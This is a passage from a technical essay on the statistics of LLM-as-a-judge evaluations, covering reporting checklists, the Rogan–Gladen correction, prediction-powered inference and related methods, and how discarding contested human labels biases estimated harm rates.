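De Groot and colleagues ask medical researchers who correct for missing diagnoses to report how many patients lacked one and how those patients differed from the rest. For an LLM grader, the equivalent is a short list:

- How the researchers drew the sample, with selection probabilities if these were unequal.
- How many people labelled each item, and how the researchers combined the labels.
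- The contested share, and the number of items the researchers removed at each stage, including ties, skipped items and items that the grader failed to score.
- The grader's accuracy on the full sample, on agreed items and on contested items, with the number of items and a confidence interval for each.
- The counts of correct and incorrect grades for each label, so that readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and kappa.
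- The coverage, if the grader leaves some items undecided, and what happens to those items.
- The individual votes, or at least the vote split for each item.

In the running example, a developer could report most of this in a few sentences: "Three people labelled 1,000 randomly chosen responses and disagreed on 120. The grader matched the majority label on 93.0% of all responses (95% interval 91.4% to 94.6%), on 97.5% of the 880 where the raters agreed, and on 60% of the 120 where they disagreed. It correctly labelled 20 of the 50 harmful responses and 910 of the 950 harmless ones."

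## Correcting the rates that a grader reports

After validating a grader, developers usually publish a rate from it, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that it flagged as harmful. In the running example, the grader flagged 6% of responses, and 5% were harmful by majority vote. The two figures are close only because the 30 harmful responses that the grader missed nearly offset the 40 harmless ones it flagged. If 20% of another chatbot's responses were harmful and the grader made both kinds of mistake at the same rates as before, it would flag only about 11% of that chatbot's responses.

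### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The grader flags some responses that are harmful and some that are not, so

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this adjustment for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM graders. For the second chatbot, the adjusted rate is (0.114 + 0.958 − 1) / (0.400 + 0.958 − 1), or 20%.

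The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which the grader flags harmful responses minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Here it is 0.36, so if two chatbots' true rates of harmful responses differed by ten percentage points, their flagged rates would differ by only 3.6 points.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

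The correction needs sensitivity and specificity separately, and the two can differ widely. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether the feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

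Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which hid the problem. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback has an accuracy of

0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 25% = 91%

Even a program that accepted all the feedback as valid would score 92.5%. The judge would report that 5.6% of the feedback was invalid, not far below the true 7.5%. For a worse model, whose feedback was invalid 30% of the time, the same judge would report only 10%.

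The judge that misses more can have the higher accuracy, as with the two judges at Meta. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy at the same mix of the two would be only about 82%.

Combining the judges by majority vote reduced the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback from 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge to 14.8. Repairing missing judgements reduced it to 4.8, but the majority still rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges rejected, which reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. They then reduced it to 1.2 points by using the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, with human labels for five models, to estimate every judge's two error rates and every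 model's true rate together. This method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption.

### What happens when the error rates come from agreed items

Suppose a grader flags 17% of a chatbot's 50,000 responses. People label a random 1,000 of them, and the developer uses the majority vote as the truth.

| | Agreed | Contested | All |
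|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| of which the grader flags | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Harmless responses | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| of which the grader flags | 21 | 69 | 90 |

On all 1,000 responses, sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.90, so the corrected rate is

(0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10%

which is the true rate. On the 760 agreed responses, sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity 0.97. A developer who uses those values gets

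(0.17 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.92 = 15.2%

The raw figure was seven percentage points too high, and this correction removes less than two of them. With a specificity of 0.97, the formula estimates that about 2.5% of all responses are false alarms. The real figure is 9%, and the formula counts most of the false alarms it misses as harm.

The error depends on the true harm rate. If the chatbot had never given a harmful answer, the grader would still have flagged 10% of its answers, and the same correction would have given a harm rate of 7.6%. If half of its answers had been harmful, the correction would have given 45.7%. The correction therefore overstates low rates and understates high ones, which makes the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one look smaller than it is.

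Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the validation sample has a different share of harmful items from the population, so developers can label extra harmful responses. But the grader must be as accurate on harmful items in the sample as on harmful items in the population, and likewise for harmless ones. Filtering for rater agreement breaks this condition, because the harmful responses that remain are easier to recognise.

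### Why the confidence interval gives no warning

A 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of

[f(1 − f) / n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the fraction of the n graded responses that the grader flagged, r is the corrected rate, Se is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful responses, and Sp is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless responses. Lee and colleagues use this formula with small adjustments for small samples. The terms in the brackets measure only how much each figure would vary from one random sample to another, not how the responses that raters agreed on differ from those the developer removed.

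The interval runs from 7.2% to 12.8% with all 1,000 labels, and from 13.7% to 16.7% with only the 760 agreed ones. The second interval misses the true rate and is also little more than half as wide, because the grader makes fewer mistakes on agreed items and its J is higher. Ten times as many agreed responses would make the problem worse, because the interval would narrow to between 14.6% and 15.8% and still exclude the true rate.

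Comparing the grader's flag rate on the agreed responses with its rate on all responses can catch the problem. The grader flagged 17% of all the responses but only 78 of the 760 agreed ones, or 10.3%. In a random sample of that size, the two rates would rarely differ by more than three points. The check needs no extra labels, but if the researchers deliberately balanced the sample, it works only after they weight the sample to undo the balancing. It can also miss a filter that removes flagged and unflagged responses in equal proportion.

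### Adding the human-minus-grader difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity:

estimated rate = grader's rate on all items + average of (human label − grader label) on the labelled sample

A label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the example, people called 100 of the 1,000 responses harmful and the grader flagged 170, so the average difference is −7 points and the estimate is 17 − 7 = 10%. The method works no matter how biased the grader is, as long as the labelled items come from the same population as the rest.

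The human label can also be a fraction, because the method estimates an average. If two of three raters call a response harmful, the developer can enter 0.67. The result is then the average share of raters who would call a response harmful, so contested items don't need a single right answer. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't allow fractional labels in its basic form. Lee and colleagues assume that people do not disagree or that a set procedure has resolved their disagreements.

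Prediction-powered inference fails in much the same way when contested items are missing. On the 760 agreed responses, people found 60 harmful and the grader flagged 78, a difference of −2.4 points, so correcting with these responses alone gives an estimate of 14.6%. On the 240 contested responses, people found 40 harmful and the grader flagged 92, a difference of −21.7 points. The contested responses are 24% of the sample but account for about three-quarters of the full correction.

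A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the grader counts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all items − grader's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ is approximately r(1 − r)J / [f(1 − f)], where r is the true rate. In the example, the best λ is about 0.45. The next table shows the results of each method on the same labels, with 95% intervals in brackets.

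| Method | All 1,000 labels | 760 agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10.0% (8.1 to 11.9) | 7.9% (6.0 to 9.8) |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% (7.2 to 12.8) | 15.2% (13.7 to 16.7) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.0% (8.0 to 12.0) | 14.6% (13.3 to 15.9) |
| PPI++ | 10.0% (8.5 to 11.5) | 12.8% (11.7 to 13.9) |

None of the intervals computed from agreed labels contains the true rate. Counting the agreed human labels alone underestimates the rate because, in this example, people disagreed more often about harmful responses than harmless ones.

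With all the labels, two of the corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone. This problem is common. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when the true rate is 10%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 93% on both before the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to improve on the human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they present as an easier task.

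### Why each item needs a known chance of selection

Developers often want to label a larger share of the flagged responses, since harm is rare among the others. In the example, the grader flags 8,500 of the 50,000 responses, and 4,500 of those are harmless. It passes the other 41,500, and 1,000 of those are harmful. If people labeled 500 from each group, they would find about 265 false alarms and 12 missed harmful responses, so the average human-minus-grader difference in the sample would be (12 − 265) / 1,000, or −25.3 points. Adding that to the grader's rate of 17% gives a harm rate of −8.3%.

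The developer can repair this with inverse-probability weights, which are 17 for the flagged group and 83 for the other. The weighted difference is

(12 × 83 − 265 × 17) / 50,000 = −7.0 points

and the estimate is 10% again.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, build this weighting into a method they call design-based supervised learning. It replaces the missing human label for each item with

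g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

where g is a prediction of the human label, Y is the human label itself, R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the item was chosen for labelling. In the simplest case, g is the grader's label. The researchers usually train a model to predict the human label from the grader's label and other information, using separate parts of the data for training and estimation. The average of these values is the corrected rate, and researchers can also use them in a regression, for example to test whether longer prompts produce more harmful answers.

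The method's central condition is that π must be known and above zero for every item. Deleting contested items breaks this condition, just as it rules out ordinary inverse-probability weighting. Suppose people label 1,000 of 50,000 responses and the developer then discards the 240 contested ones. Setting π to 0.02 for every response would be wrong, because the true probability of a usable label is 0.02 for responses on which the raters would agree and 0 for the others.

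Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on 18 datasets. On a misinformation dataset, the LLM was right 77.6% of the time. Rates calculated directly from its labels were off by nine percentage points on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, design-based supervised learning removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true rate 96% of the time. It was modestly more precise than the expert labels alone, with a typical error of 4.3 points instead of 5.0. On a toxicity dataset, where the LLM was right only 56.6% of the time, it was barely more precise (4.9 points instead of 5.0). The researchers caution that the method can be sensitive to errors in the expert labels.

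### How many human reviews a study needs

Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives a formula for planning such a study. Let n* be the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a grader, N the number of items the grader scores, π the share that people also label, and ρ² the squared correlation between the human labels and the best prediction of them from the grader's output. The design is precise enough if

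N / n* = 1 + (1 − ρ²) × (1 − π) / π

For example, if 200 human labels alone would have been enough and ρ² is 0.7, then 65 human labels and 2,000 grader scores give the same precision. Extra grader scores help less and less, because the number of human labels can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which here is 60. With a poor grader, they hardly help. When n* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the grader scores from 200 to 400 only reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92.

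Researchers have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and filtering for agreement inflates the estimate. In the 50,000-response example, ρ² is 0.31 on all the labelled responses and 0.67 on those where the raters agree. A developer who wants the precision of 1,000 human labels needs about 690 reviews but would plan for about 340 using the filtered estimate. Even a proper random sample of 340 would give only the precision of about 490 human labels.

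*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2. Keeping only the items where raters agree could also hide a ρ² that low. The paper recommends choosing the items for human labelling at random and tuning the judge's prompt on different items.

### Reusing error rates for another model

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives wide intervals, but it remains attractive because developers can measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to many models. Fiedler tested this shortcut on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Fiedler compared each model's estimated accuracy with its true accuracy.

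In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the two models needed different corrections. The error from such a mismatch grows in proportion to 1/J. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

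Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and weakening the claim if J is low or the difference is large. These checks can miss a problem. In mathematics, the two models were practically equal and the difference in J was within sampling error, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler also notes that the checks would not detect a mismatch between the labelled responses and the ones the grader scores later. An agreement filter creates that mismatch and also inflates J, from 0.70 to 0.92 in the example above.

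### Remedies from content analysis

Content analysts have the same problem with human coders, whose mistakes also bias the reported rates. One of their remedies, matrix back-calculation, extends the Rogan–Gladen correction to any number of categories. Researchers tabulate how often coders assign each category to items of each true category, then invert the table to recover the true shares. In simulations, this often removed much of the bias when researchers had adequate information about the coders' mistakes. To obtain the true categories, the people who wrote the coding rules can classify a set of test items. The reference label is then whatever the rules require, so researchers have no reason to leave out items on which ordinary coders disagree.

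Lee and colleagues simulated the same method for an LLM judge that rated 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and avoided the extremes. The judge put about 312 papers in the "weak accept" category, but only 250 belonged there. A correction based on 200 labelled papers lowered the estimate to about 265. The correction could also work for a safety grader that sorts responses into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, but it would need enough labelled examples of every category, including the contested middle one.

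Few researchers who use automated classifiers have adopted such methods. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% stated that the classifier's mistakes might introduce error, and one study corrected for it. The studies came from earlier reviews and predate the spread of LLM graders, so they don't show how common corrections are now.

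The same paper gives an example of what goes wrong when the mistakes are not random. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, matched human labels on 92% of 448,000 online comments, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression that accounted for such disclosures, Perspective's labels produced a small negative association between a comment's likes and its toxicity, while the human labels produced no detectable association.

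TeBlunthuis and colleagues then simulated classifiers that were right 72% to 74% of the time, with 100 to 400 human labels, and compared four corrections. When the classifier's mistakes were related to the outcome under study, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Only their method, which models how the mistakes depend on the other variables, worked in all four situations they tested. A method that uses published error rates without item-level labels worked in none. A safety team comparing two models has a similar problem if the grader's mistakes depend on which model wrote the response, so it needs labelled responses from both, including contested ones.
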